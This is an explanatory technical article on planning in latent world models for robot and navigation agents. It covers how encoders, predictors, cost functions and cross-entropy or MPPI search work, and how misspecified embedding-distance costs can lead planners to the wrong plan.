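# Planning by minimizing a learned cost in a latent world model

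## What planning in a latent world model involves

Planning in a latent world model means choosing actions by search. The agent has a world model, a learned network that predicts how the surroundings will change when the agent acts. Before the agent acts, a planning program runs many candidate action sequences through this network, assigns each predicted outcome a number called its cost, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. The model is called "latent" because it predicts lists of learned features that represent an image, rather than the image itself. Researchers have tried such planners mostly on robot arms and in simulated navigation, often with a picture of the desired end state as the goal. The model may mispredict what an action sequence will do, and, separately, the cost may be low for an outcome nobody wanted.

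### From camera image to action

A small navigation task involves every part of the method. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Wall, an environment in which a wall with a door separates two rooms. The agent, a dot seen from above, starts at a random place in one room and must reach a place in the other. The only description of the destination is a goal image, which shows the dot already there. Each action moves the dot a short distance in x and y. Later work, including *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026), reuses the task.

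The world model consists of two networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an image $o$ into a latent state $z$. Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large image collection, and left its weights unchanged. It divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and outputs 384 numbers for each, so one latent state holds about 75,000 numbers. The predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. For Wall, it learned from 1,920 random trajectories of 50 steps each, without rewards or demonstrations of how to get through the door.

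Feeding the predictor its own output again and again yields a rollout, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, $H$. Planning then becomes an optimization problem over the actions $a_1$ to $a_H$. In the notation of Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, lightly adapted:

$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$$

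$$(a_1^*, \dots, a_H^*) = \arg\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \; \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $o_1$ is the current image, $o_g$ is the goal image, and a hat marks a prediction. The planner searches for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to the encoded goal. The network weights stay fixed during the search.

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, list their settings for Wall, which make it possible to follow one decision in full:

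1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into latent states.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences. Each covers six predictor steps, and each predictor step stands for five small moves, so a sequence describes 30 moves.
3. The predictor rolls out all 300 sequences, and the planner computes the squared distance from each predicted final state to the goal's latent state.
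4. The planner keeps the ten cheapest sequences, refits its sampling distribution to them and draws 300 more. This procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM). After 30 rounds it has examined 9,000 sequences.
5. The agent executes the average of the sequences that survived.

With these settings, the agent executes all 30 moves without taking a new image. The alternative is model predictive control (MPC), in which the agent executes only the first part of the plan, takes a new image and plans again from there. Errors have less time to build up because each new plan starts from a real observation. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on Wall, and the agent succeeded 74% of the time when it executed the whole plan at once and 96% of the time when it replanned.

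A planner that replans still needs a suitable horizon. A longer horizon takes more computation. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that prediction errors also accumulate along the rollout and can spoil the plan. A short horizon has a different drawback in the Wall task, where the dot may first have to move away from its destination to reach the door. A rollout that stops before the dot comes out on the other side covers only the detour.

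### Training the world model

The setup above is one instance of a family that Terver and colleagues call JEPA world models, after the joint-embedding predictive architecture. They reduce the family to a common recipe. During training, the predictor $P$ receives the encoded recent images and the encoded actions, and its output has to match the encoding of the next image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left\lVert P\big(E(o^b_{t-w:t}),\, A(a^b_{t-w:t})\big) - E(o^b_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

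$E$ is the encoder, $A$ is a small network that encodes actions, $w$ is the number of past frames in the window, and $B$ is the batch size. This loss is the only training signal for the dynamics. At test time, a search procedure minimizes the distance to the encoded goal, as in the planning formula.

PlaNet, an earlier planner that also searched in a latent space, learned to reconstruct images and predict rewards, and its search maximized the predicted reward. A JEPA world model learns neither, so nothing in its training data marks one state as better than another, and the task is defined only when someone supplies a goal image. Terver and colleagues consider this a strength because nobody has to design a reward, but also a limitation because a task defined by accumulated reward needs a separate reward model. Another weakness they name is that the predictor outputs a single future, and training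 on squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible ones. In a room where a door is sometimes locked, that average may not correspond to anything that can happen.

Some of these methods train the encoder together with the predictor. The encoder can then drive the prediction loss to zero by mapping every image to the same vector, a failure called collapse. This would make planning impossible, because every state would be at distance zero from every goal. Zhou and colleagues avoid collapse by freezing a pretrained encoder. Maes and colleagues train theirs from scratch and add a second loss term that keeps the embeddings spread out by pushing them towards a Gaussian distribution.

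This method combines older ideas. Engineers have long used model predictive control with hand-derived equations of motion. In their 2018 work on world models, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained controllers on top of learned latent dynamics, and in 2019 PlaNet used online search in a latent space. Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed the joint-embedding architecture and, in Terver and colleagues' account, made planning by model predictive control the core of an autonomous agent.

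### How a planner differs from a trained policy

The main alternative to planning is a policy, a network that maps an observation (and perhaps a goal) directly to an action. All the optimization happens during training, and at test time the network runs once per action. Zhou and colleagues argue that a policy must therefore already contain a solution to every task it will be given, whereas a planner computes a solution at test time.

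Whether that helps depends on the data. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a latent planner, PLDM, with five ways of training policies in a two-room environment much like Wall. Given three million steps of good data, the policies reached the goal in 86% to 100% of trials and the planner in 80%. When the researchers removed every trajectory that passed through the door, four of the policies fell to between 8% and 26%, and the planner to 34%. The fifth, HILP, which learns a space where distance reflects the number of steps between states, stayed at 100%. The planner was not the best method in either condition, but when trained on as few as five maze layouts, it found its way through new ones where the policies failed.

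The planner also handled a change of task without retraining. Sobal and colleagues kept the trained model and flipped the sign of the cost, so that the search maximized the distance to a given state instead of minimizing it. This made the agent flee from a pursuer. Four of the five policy methods could not attempt this task because they can only approach a goal. The fifth, HILP, could attempt it by reversing the direction it follows in its latent space, but the planner kept a larger distance from the pursuer.

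Such a planner is an explicit optimizer because the quantity it minimizes is a formula in the program, separate from the network that predicts the dynamics. A programmer can read the formula, compute it for any predicted state, and replace it with another. The planner in *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) ranks candidate plans by latent distance alone. A policy contains no such formula, since its training objective is present only through its effect on the weights.

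A cost such as the squared distance between two latent states is easy to read, but it doesn't show which differences between two pictures produce a large distance, because that depends on the encoder. The line between planners and policies also isn't always sharp. TD-MPC2, for example, plans by maximizing predicted reward, but it uses a learned policy to give its search a good starting point.

Search is also slow. Sobal and colleagues found that evaluation was about 100 times slower with their planner than with the policies, and Zhou and colleagues report that planning a single action sequence took 53 seconds on one graphics card. Much of this delay comes from large latent states. Maes and colleagues use a far more compact latent state and plan up to 48 times faster.

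### Predicted cost, realized cost and task outcome

When a plan fails, three quantities help locate the fault. The predicted cost is what the planner minimized, $\lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert^2$. The realized cost is $\lVert \mathrm{enc}(o_{H+1}) - z_g \rVert^2$, the same formula applied to the encoding of $o_{H+1}$, the real final image from the agent's camera after it executes the plan. The task outcome is whether the agent succeeded, according to a test that does not use the learned cost. For example, Sobal and colleagues count a trial as a success if the agent comes within 1.4 pixels of the goal in an image 64 pixels wide.

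A gap between predicted and realized cost is model error. Agrawal and colleagues measure it as realized cost minus predicted cost and call it the model-simulator gap. A large positive value means that the plan turned out worse than the model predicted. Terver and colleagues give an example from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the arm had to pick an object out of a bin. When the researchers decoded the predicted latent states into images, the images showed that the arm had picked up the object. In the simulator, the same actions took the arm to the target location without the object.

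Planning may also fail without such a gap, when the search misses a good plan that the model would have rated well. Terver and colleagues ran two search methods on the same Wall model with the same squared-distance cost. CEM succeeded in 78.8% of trials. Gradient descent, which adjusts a plan step by step in the direction that lowers its predicted cost, succeeded in 1.1%. These success rates alone don't show whether gradient descent missed good plans or found bad ones that the model wrongly rated as excellent, but the individual runs support the explanation that it missed good plans. In some runs, the search settled in a local minimum of the cost with the dot at the edge of the image. In others, the dot ran into the wall without finding the door. The strongest evidence of a search failure is another plan with a lower predicted cost than the one the search returned.

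Cost misspecification is a gap between realized cost and task outcome. The agent reaches a low-cost state without completing the task. Perfect predictions would not help, because ranking outcomes by cost gives a different order from the designer's own ranking.

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) tested the cost on the door task without using the predictor. They rendered an image of the agent, a ball, at every permitted position, encoded each image and computed its distance to the encoded goal. The distances were informative near the goal, but farther away they could favor a position on the wrong side of the wall, which looks much like the goal image but is a long way from the goal by any open route. When they planned with this cost, the ball in their matched example stayed in its starting room until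 time ran out. They then trained a small add-on network that changed only the cost, leaving the encoder, world model and search settings unchanged. Success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 trials, and from 6 to 24 of 25 when the goal was in the other room.

Plain latent distance seems to be a less reliable cost with some encoders and setups than with others, since Zhou and colleagues reached 96% on Wall with a cost of the same kind. But Mylonas and Spyropoulos found the problem with both DINOv2 and I-JEPA, the encoder they chose. Neither encoder's map consistently ordered positions by walking distance.

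In practice these causes often occur together. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) uses a Wall variant with two doors, one blocked at random, and a goal just behind the stretch of wall between them. A DINO-WM-type planner reached the goal in 19 of 50 trials, and in 24 of its 31 failures the agent ended up pressed against the wall opposite the goal. The cost seems misspecified, since an image of the agent there shares patches with the goal image. The model may also contribute to the failures, because both doors look alike in the image and a predictor that outputs one future cannot represent the chance that a door is open.

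Whether a cost is adequate also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact, and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. With five-step rollouts, success across sixteen Meta-World tasks was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at the longer distance, so its prediction errors explain almost none of the drop. The cost was correct at the goal, where the distance is zero, but failed on the states in between, because a useful first move, such as positioning the gripper before a grasp, can increase the distance. Extending the learned model's rollouts as far as a distant goal raised success from 30% to 47%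 without any change to the cost. The same distance can therefore be adequate when rollouts reach the goal and it only has to identify arrival, but inadequate when they stop short and it has to measure progress.

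## Choosing the cost the planner minimizes

A planner's cost has to specify how to compare a predicted state with the goal, and which predicted states to compare. The simplest version, the squared distance from the last predicted state to the encoded goal image, can be lowest for the wrong plan even when every prediction is exact. Researchers have tried other distances, averages along the path, extra readings from the robot's joints, and several kinds of learned cost. A constructed example with small numbers helps to compare them.

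### A worked example: the cup left behind

A robot hand stands next to a cup. The goal image shows the hand holding the cup 30 cm to the right. The hand moves 5 cm per step, and grasping the cup takes two steps. Let $x$ be the position of the hand and $y$ that of the cup, in units of 10 cm, so that both are 0 at the start and 3 in the goal image. Suppose that the encoder turns the scene into two numbers, $z = (4x, y)$. The hand gets the larger factor because the arm fills much more of the image than the cup does. The squared distance to the goal is then

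$$C = 16\,(x-3)^2 + (y-3)^2$$

which is 153 at the start. With a horizon of six steps, two plans compete:

- The hand moves to the target without the cup, ending at $x = 3$, $y = 0$. The cost is $0 + 9 = 9$.
- The hand grasps the cup and carries it for the remaining four steps, ending at $x = 2$, $y = 2$. The cost is $16 + 1 = 17$.

The planner picks the empty-handed plan, and the cup does not move. The predicted cost matches the realized cost exactly, whereas in the bin-picking failure described earlier, the model wrongly predicted a grasp. Replanning does not help, because the hand would first have to go back for the cup, and every state it can reach in the next six steps costs at least 9. The best plan is therefore to stand still.

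If the hand's weight is $w$ instead of 16, the carrying plan costs $w + 1$, and the planner leaves the cup behind when $w > 8$. A horizon of eight steps would also solve the problem, because the complete carry ends with a cost of 0. The weighting therefore matters when the rollout stops short of the goal or when no available plan reaches it exactly.

### Variants of embedding distance

The squared distance, usually called L2 in this literature, has a close relative in L1, the sum of absolute differences:

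$$C_{L2} = \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert_2^2, \qquad C_{L1} = \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert_1$$

Squaring penalizes one large error more heavily than several moderate ones. In the cup example with a hand factor of 2.5 instead of 4, the L2 cost is 9 for the empty-handed plan and 7.25 for the carrying plan, so the planner carries the cup. The L1 costs are 3 and 3.5, so the planner leaves it.

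Terver and colleagues compared L1 and L2 distances on eight evaluations, from mazes to robot arms. With CEM as the search method, their own best model did better with L2 on all eight. The gap was largest on the Wall task, where success was 78.8% with L2 and 46.7% with L1, but it was a percentage point or less on several robot tasks. They conclude that L2 is consistently better, though the older DINO-WM model sometimes did slightly better with L1. For example, it scored 45.1% with L1 and 44.8% with L2 on Meta-World's reaching task. They do not explain why the choice matters so much on Wall.

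Another variant averages the distance over the whole rollout:

$$C_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=2}^{H+1} \lVert \hat z_t - z_g \rVert_2^2$$

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares a cost averaged over the predicted path with one computed from the final state alone. The test used SLIM, a simulated benchmark in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a colored zone. In 400 paired trials with one trained model, the planner succeeded 33.5% of the time with the path average and 8.3% with the final state alone. A plausible reason is that the average rewards early progress and depends less on the last prediction, which is the least reliable.

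Averaging the cost over the path favors early progress, which can also bring back a failure that a longer horizon had fixed. In the cup example with eight steps, a planner using the final-state cost chooses the complete carry, which scores 0, over the empty hand, which scores 9. With the path average, it chooses the empty hand, which scores 36.5, over the carry, which scores 67.5, because the first two steps of the carry are a grasp that brings nothing closer to the goal image.

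### Adding joint and gripper readings

A robot usually knows the positions of its own joints and gripper far more precisely than a camera image shows them. Such readings are known as proprioception, and a planner can add them to the cost as a second distance:

$$C = C_{\text{vis}} + \alpha\, C_{\text{prop}}$$

Terver and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in their simulated environments. Models with proprioception did consistently better than models that had only images. On Meta-World, without proprioception, the arm got close to its goal and then oscillated around it. Their explanation is that small arm movements near the goal hardly change the image embedding, so the cost is almost flat where the planner needs precision. A larger encoder may make this worse. In one Meta-World task, relative differences in distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with their large encoder than with their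 small one.

However, part of the gain may come from better predictions rather than from the cost term, because the models with joint readings also received those readings during training and learned to predict them.

Joint readings also contain no information about the cup. Suppose the hand's weight from the image alone is 6, so the carrying plan costs 7, less than the empty-handed plan's 9. If the joint term adds $3(x-3)^2$, the weight rises to 9, the carrying plan costs 10, and the planner leaves the cup behind. The two Meta-World tasks on which Terver and colleagues measured success, Reach and Reach-Wall, could not reveal this problem because they only require the arm to reach a position.

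### Why embedding distance can mislead

The numbers in the cup example are invented, but real encoders also represent some parts of a scene much more strongly than others. In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) trained two versions of the same world model and planned with the same squared distance in both. One version used the Gaussian term from LeWorldModel to prevent collapse. The other was trained to identify the action taken between two consecutive latent states. On Visual Scene, where one arm controls a drawer, a window, two buttons and a cube, the Gaussian version succeeded in 58% of trials and the action-identifying version in 80%. A random policy reached 52% in a single run, so the Gaussian version was barely better than chance.

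Boylan and Hokamp suggest that a predicted state can be "close in agent pose while still missing the target object configuration". This is the cup failure in a real system, but they offer it as an interpretation. They did not break the results down by object, so the results don't show which objects the failed plans left in the wrong state. They also mention that the better model had a lower prediction error, but its latent states were about a quarter as spread out, which by itself makes squared errors smaller.

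Their exploratory runs on a puzzle with a grid of buttons give more direct evidence. A linear probe on the latent states of the action-identifying model recovered the arm's pose almost perfectly but could not recover the state of the buttons at all, so a distance between those latent states cannot penalize a wrong button. That model solved 34% of the puzzles, while the model with the Gaussian term, whose latent states did contain the state of the buttons, solved 50%. Each model was trained only once, so the difference in success is only suggestive.

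In an extreme case, the encoder discards all the information the task depends on. LeWorldModel solves 98% of trials on Push-T, a task in which a disc pushes a large T-shaped block to a target pose. On SLIM, Strohm and colleagues found that it succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials. Little of the image changes when the disc moves or touches a small object, so an encoder that ignores both has almost no added training loss. A probe that tried to locate the disc from the latent state did no better than guessing the average position. Across 1,000 random action sequences, the cost varied by about 0.1% of its mean, too little to guide the search. Strohm and colleagues then added a training loss that required the action to be predictable from consecutive latent states. With the same cost formula, the variation rose to 14% and success rose to 35%. Most of those successes came from a tier that only requires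 moving the disc to a zone. On the hard pushing tier, where a policy that ignores the goal scores zero, success rose from 0.3% to 16%.

Embedding distance is also symmetric, so the distance from state A to state B equals the distance from B to A, but many physical tasks take more steps in one direction than the other. For example, dropping a cube into a deep bin may take one step and getting it out may take twenty, yet the distance between the two images is the same both ways.

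The distance also doesn't account for what lies between two similar-looking states, such as the wall in the door task. Mylonas and Spyropoulos measured this in four room layouts by comparing raw I-JEPA distance with the length of the shortest open route. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the position with the shorter route had the lower cost in 48.5% of cases, which is about chance. Near the doorway, 39.2% of the steps that shortened the route raised the cost.

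One remedy is to keep the same cost but give the planner closer goals. Strohm and colleagues gave their planner three goal images in turn: the disc behind the object, the object halfway to the zone, and the object in the zone. Success rose from 27% to 62% on the medium pushing tier and from 16% to 55% on the hard one. In the cup example, an intermediate image of the hand closed around the cup would have the same effect, since a six-step rollout from there reaches the final goal. However, someone has to know the right stages and provide an image of each.

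### Predicted reward and terminal value

TD-MPC2 does not use a goal image. Its world model includes a network that predicts the reward of each step and another that estimates the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward to expect from there on. Written as a cost, the quantity it minimizes is

$$C = -\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat r(\hat z_t, a_t) \;+\; \gamma^{H}\, \hat V(\hat z_{H+1}) \right]$$

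where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The value network learns by temporal-difference learning: its estimate for one state moves towards the reward received there plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In this way, information about a distant reward travels backwards, one step at a time, to the states that lead to it.

The terminal value lets a short search account for what happens after the horizon. Suppose the agent in the door task receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent plans five steps ahead. One plan heads for the door and ends seven steps from the goal. Another ends against the wall, close to the goal in the image but thirteen steps away by the open route. Neither plan collects any reward within five steps. An accurate value network would rate their final states at $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ and $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$, so the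 planner would choose the plan that heads for the door. This form of cost also suits tasks without a goal image, such as running as fast as possible.

This approach needs rewards in the training data. Terver and colleagues note that DINO-WM outperformed TD-MPC2 in a comparison that withheld rewards from both. The learned reward and value estimates are also tied to one task. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that a new goal may require new estimates even when the dynamics stay the same. Finally, the reward can be misspecified. If a designer rewards moving the hand toward the target rather than moving the cup there, the planner will leave the cup behind even with a perfect value network.

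### Learning a cost from the order of states

If a trajectory ends at the goal, its later states are usually closer to success than its earlier ones. A learned cost can use this order without any reward labels. The add-on network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained for the door task transforms both latent states before the planner compares them:

$$c_\theta(z, z_g) = \frac{1}{ND} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert A_\theta(z_i) - A_\theta(z_{g,i}) \rVert^2$$

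Here $z_i$ is the embedding of one of the $N$ image patches, $D$ is its length, and $A_\theta$ is a small network that starts out changing nothing. For an earlier state $e$ and a later state $l$ on the same successful route, training minimizes

$$\max\{0,\; m + c_\theta(l, z_g) - c_\theta(e, z_g)\}$$

so the penalty disappears once the later state is cheaper by at least the margin $m$.

The method gets its first successful routes from starting positions near the goal, where the raw distance works. Once the network has learned from those, the planner starts from farther away, in eight widening bands around each of twelve goals. In total, 5,721 of 6,121 attempts succeeded. In a second environment, a U-shaped maze, the learned cost raised success from 41 to 48 of 50 trials, and all the improvement came from trials that required a detour.

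Training used one fixed wall and door, but the network's cost also improved in the four layouts where they were moved. For positions in the room opposite the goal, it ordered 77.1% of pairs correctly, up from 48.5%. Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran no planning trials in these layouts. The learned cost is still symmetric because it is a squared distance between two transformed states.

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, dropped the symmetry. Their temporal cost estimates how many steps separate a state $s$ from a goal $g$:

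$$d_\psi(z_s, z_g) = \lVert \phi(z_s) - \phi(z_g) \rVert_2 + \max_k\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\eta_k(z_s) - \eta_k(z_g)\big)$$

The functions $\phi$ and $\eta$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a feature $\eta_k$ is 5 at the state and 2 at the goal, it contributes 3 to the cost of going from the state to the goal and nothing to the cost of going back. The training data are recorded demonstrations without rewards. For two states at times $i$ and $j$ of the same demonstration, the target for the cost is $j - i$. For states from different demonstrations, a second loss term pushes the cost above a fixed margin.

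Bai and Xiong then planned with the same trained model under both costs. The temporal cost was slightly better on two tasks without objects: navigation between two rooms, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must match a target configuration. It was worse on the two tasks that involve contact. On Push-T, success was 69% with the temporal cost and 86% with plain L2, and on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, 77% and 82%. Bai and Xiong therefore use L2 for these two tasks. The temporal training still seems to help on them, because it also trains the encoder. Planning with L2, their model reached 82% on Cube, compared with 68% for LeWorldModel.

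Almost all the Push-T failures under the temporal cost came after the disc had touched the block. In 50 trials there were about 14 such failures, compared with 6 under L2. The temporal cost tracked elapsed time in demonstrations more closely than L2 did, even near contact, but it guided the final alignment less well. Using the temporal cost far from the block and L2 near it gave a 78% success rate, and changing gradually from one to the other gave 84%, but neither did better than L2 alone. The size of the gap between the two costs is less certain than its direction. When Bai and Xiong trained five new models and tested each on 200 goals, the average success rate was 76% with L2 and 71% with the temporal cost.

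The advantage of Bai and Xiong's model on Reacher also depends on how the planner combines the states of a rollout. They give the final state a weight of 0.3 and the path average a weight of 0.7. When the planner used only the final state, success fell from 96% to 74% for their model and from 94% to 86% for LeWorldModel, so LeWorldModel did better.

### Learning a cost from preferences between trajectories

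A cost can also score a whole trajectory. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Traj-LeWM*, train a network $q$ to assign each step a non-negative number, and average these numbers over the trajectory $\tau$:

$$J(\tau, g) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} q\big(z_t,\; z_{t+1} - z_t,\; z_g - z_t,\; p_t\big)$$

The inputs are the current state, its change, what still separates it from the goal, and the relative position $p_t$ in the sequence. The network learns from pairs in which one trajectory, $\tau^+$, is preferable to another, $\tau^-$. It minimizes the logistic loss

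$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left[\frac{J(\tau^+) - J(\tau^-)}{\beta}\right]\right)$$

which is small when the worse trajectory has a clearly higher cost. The constant $\beta$ sets how large a difference counts as clear.

The preferred trajectory in each pair is always an expert demonstration with its own goal, so no person judges the pairs. The other trajectory is the same demonstration with a different goal, a copy with noise added to the intermediate states, or a real failure. Huang and colleagues collect the failures by running the current model on 200 tasks in the simulator after each round of training, using endpoint distance alone as the cost. Every failed attempt becomes the worse half of a pair. During planning, they rescale the trajectory cost so that it varies over a similar range to the endpoint distance, then add the two.

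The table gives success rates in percent. Within each study, the trained model stays the same and only the planning cost changes. Test protocols differ between studies, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Planning cost | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Xiong | L2 distance | 86 | 82 | 95 | 99 |
| Bai and Xiong | Temporal cost | 69 | 77 | 97 | 100 |
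| Huang and colleagues | Endpoint distance | 98 | 80 | 84 | 94 |
| Huang and colleagues | Trajectory cost alone | 78 | 69 | 94 | 80 |
| Huang and colleagues | Both combined | 99 | 88 | 93 | 94 |

The trajectory cost alone performed worse than endpoint distance on three of the four tasks. Combining the two helped on Cube and Reacher and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. In a small test on a real robot arm, the full method succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and LeWorldModel in 10. Huang and colleagues call this difference preliminary.

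They also tested whether the cost depends on the path. They paired successful and failed attempts that had nearly the same endpoint cost, and the trajectory cost ranked the successful one first in 83% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. When they added noise to the intermediate states, the cost almost always rose, but this is weaker evidence because the network had been trained to penalize the same kind of noise.

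### Whether a learned cost removes misspecification

Learned costs have corrected some specific errors, most clearly in the door task, where changing only the cost nearly doubled the success rate. But a learned cost is limited by the comparisons it was trained on, which can contain the same ambiguity as the original distance.

In the cup example, suppose that every demonstration begins with the cup already in the hand. The hand and cup then move together, 10 cm every two steps, so the number of steps remaining is $2(3 - x)$ and also $2(3 - y)$. A temporal cost that depends only on the hand fits every label, and so does one that depends only on the cup. The hand-only cost is 0 for the empty-handed plan and 2 for the carrying plan, so the planner leaves the cup behind. The cup-only cost is 6 for the empty-handed plan and 2 for the carrying plan, so the planner carries the cup. The demonstrations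 give no reason to prefer either cost, because none of them shows the hand at the target without the cup. If the encoder represents the hand more strongly, training may well produce the hand-only cost, which is the wrong one.

The labels themselves can also be wrong. The number of steps between two states in a demonstration is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest route, as Bai and Xiong acknowledge, so a demonstrator's detour makes a state look farther from the goal than it is. Their penalty for pairs from different demonstrations can also push apart two states that are only a few steps from each other. Mylonas and Spyropoulos remove loops from their successful routes, but some detours remain. They rank states from failed attempts by how close they come to successful routes, measured with the cost that is still being trained, so an error in that cost can affect its next round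 of training.

The Push-T results point to another problem that better labels might not solve. Time remaining in a demonstration is a proxy for what the designer wants. It seems to work well for getting through a door but less well for the last few millimeters of aligning a block, where the planner needs a cost that reacts to small errors in position. Plain L2 distance evidently reacts to these errors to some extent, which may be why adding the trajectory cost to endpoint distance works better than using the trajectory cost alone.

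The most direct remedy for the cup problem is to train the cost on failures from the planner's own attempts. If the planner leaves the cup behind during training and the simulator marks the attempt as a failure, Huang and colleagues' method pairs it with a demonstration in which the cup arrives. A cost that depends only on the hand can no longer fit the preference for the demonstration. Like the method of Mylonas and Spyropoulos, this requires an independent test of success. The designer has to express the intended goal in that test and can make mistakes in doing so. If the test checks only that the cup is within 2 cm of its target, an attempt that tips the cup over on arrival counts as a success, and the method never collects it as a failure.

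## Searching by sampling action sequences

Once the cost is fixed, the planner has to find the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. It cannot try them all, because actions are continuous. Sampling methods draw a batch of random sequences, roll each one out, and use the resulting costs to decide where to draw the next batch. These methods need only the model's predictions, so they work with any cost that a program can compute, even one with jumps or flat stretches. But a single decision can take thousands of predictions.

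### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein introduced the cross-entropy method in 1997, in work on simulating rare events. PlaNet, first released in 2018, was an early system that used it with a latent model learned from pixels.

The planner keeps a mean $\mu$ and a spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$ for every number in the action sequence. A sequence of five actions with four numbers each therefore has 20 means and 20 spreads. The search begins with means of zero and a preset spread, and then proceeds as follows:

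1. Draw $N$ action sequences from the Gaussian distributions with these means and spreads.
2. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the $K$ cheapest sequences, called the elites.
4. Refit the distribution to the elites, using

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n \in \text{elites}} a^{(n)}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n \in \text{elites}} \left(a^{(n)} - \mu\right)^2$$

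5. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final mean as the plan.

Suppose the plan is a single number $a$, the distance a dot moves to the right, and the goal is 2 units away, so the cost is $(a-2)^2$. The planner draws six candidates per round and keeps two. A real planner would draw new offsets from the mean each round, but to keep the arithmetic simple, both rounds here use the same six, measured in spreads: −1.3, −0.6, −0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1.

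| Round | Mean and spread before | Candidates | Elites and their costs | Mean and spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 2 | −2.6, −1.2, −0.4, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 | 1.4 (0.36), 2.2 (0.04) | 1.8 and 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 and 0.4 | 1.28, 1.56, 1.72, 1.92, 2.08, 2.24 | 1.92 (0.0064), 2.08 (0.0064) | 2.0 and 0.08 |

After two rounds the mean is at the goal and the spread has shrunk to a twenty-fifth of its initial value.

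The model has usually not rolled out the mean sequence that the search returns, which can be a problem when there are two good routes. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. Further rounds usually fix this, because a small majority on one side pulls the mean that way, but a search that stops early can return a plan worse than every one of its elites.

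### MPPI and its temperature

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) draws candidates in the same way but doesn't divide them into elites and rejects. Every candidate contributes to the new mean, with a weight that falls exponentially with its cost $C_n$:

$$w_n = \frac{\exp\left(-(C_n - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(-(C_m - C_{\min})/\lambda\right)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_n w_n\, a^{(n)}$$

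Subtracting the lowest cost, $C_{\min}$, avoids numerical problems without changing the weights. The temperature $\lambda$ determines how strongly differences in cost affect the weights. If one candidate's cost is $\lambda$ higher than another's, it gets about 37% as much weight.

With the six candidates from round 1 above and a temperature of 1, the best candidate gets 53% of the weight and the new mean is 1.76, close to the 1.8 that CEM found. At a temperature of 0.1, the best candidate gets 96% of the weight and the mean is 2.17, almost the same as that candidate. At a temperature of 10, the weights are so even that the mean is only 0.80. A low temperature makes the plan depend on very few predictions, while a high one averages good plans with bad ones.

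The right temperature depends on the scale of the cost. Multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so a temperature tuned for one encoder may not suit another. CEM uses only the order of the costs, so their scale doesn't affect it. But if the cost hardly varies between action sequences, as happened with LeWorldModel on the SLIM pushing tasks, CEM would select elites largely for reasons unrelated to the task.

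### What the search settings change

**Sample count.** Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one candidate is good, but the benefit of each extra sample shrinks quickly. In one dimension, the farthest of 100 Gaussian draws in a given direction is on average 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the farthest of 1,000 is only 3.2. Computing time, however, grows in proportion to the number of samples unless more processors share the work.

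With few elites, the mean moves farther in each round and the spread shrinks faster. The plan also depends more on each prediction, including wrong ones.

**Number of rounds.** Each round refines the previous result until the candidates are nearly identical. Extra rounds also give the search more chances to favor plans to which the model wrongly assigns a low cost.

**Initial spread.** If the search starts too narrow, it can stall before it reaches a good plan. Suppose the initial spread in the example above is 1 instead of 2. The mean moves to 0.9 in the first round and 1.08 in the second, and with the same offsets it never gets past 1.13, because the spread shrinks to a fifth in every round. The search appears to have converged, yet the best action is still almost a full unit away. If the search starts too wide, many samples go to actions that are too large to be useful or that were not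 in the model's training data.

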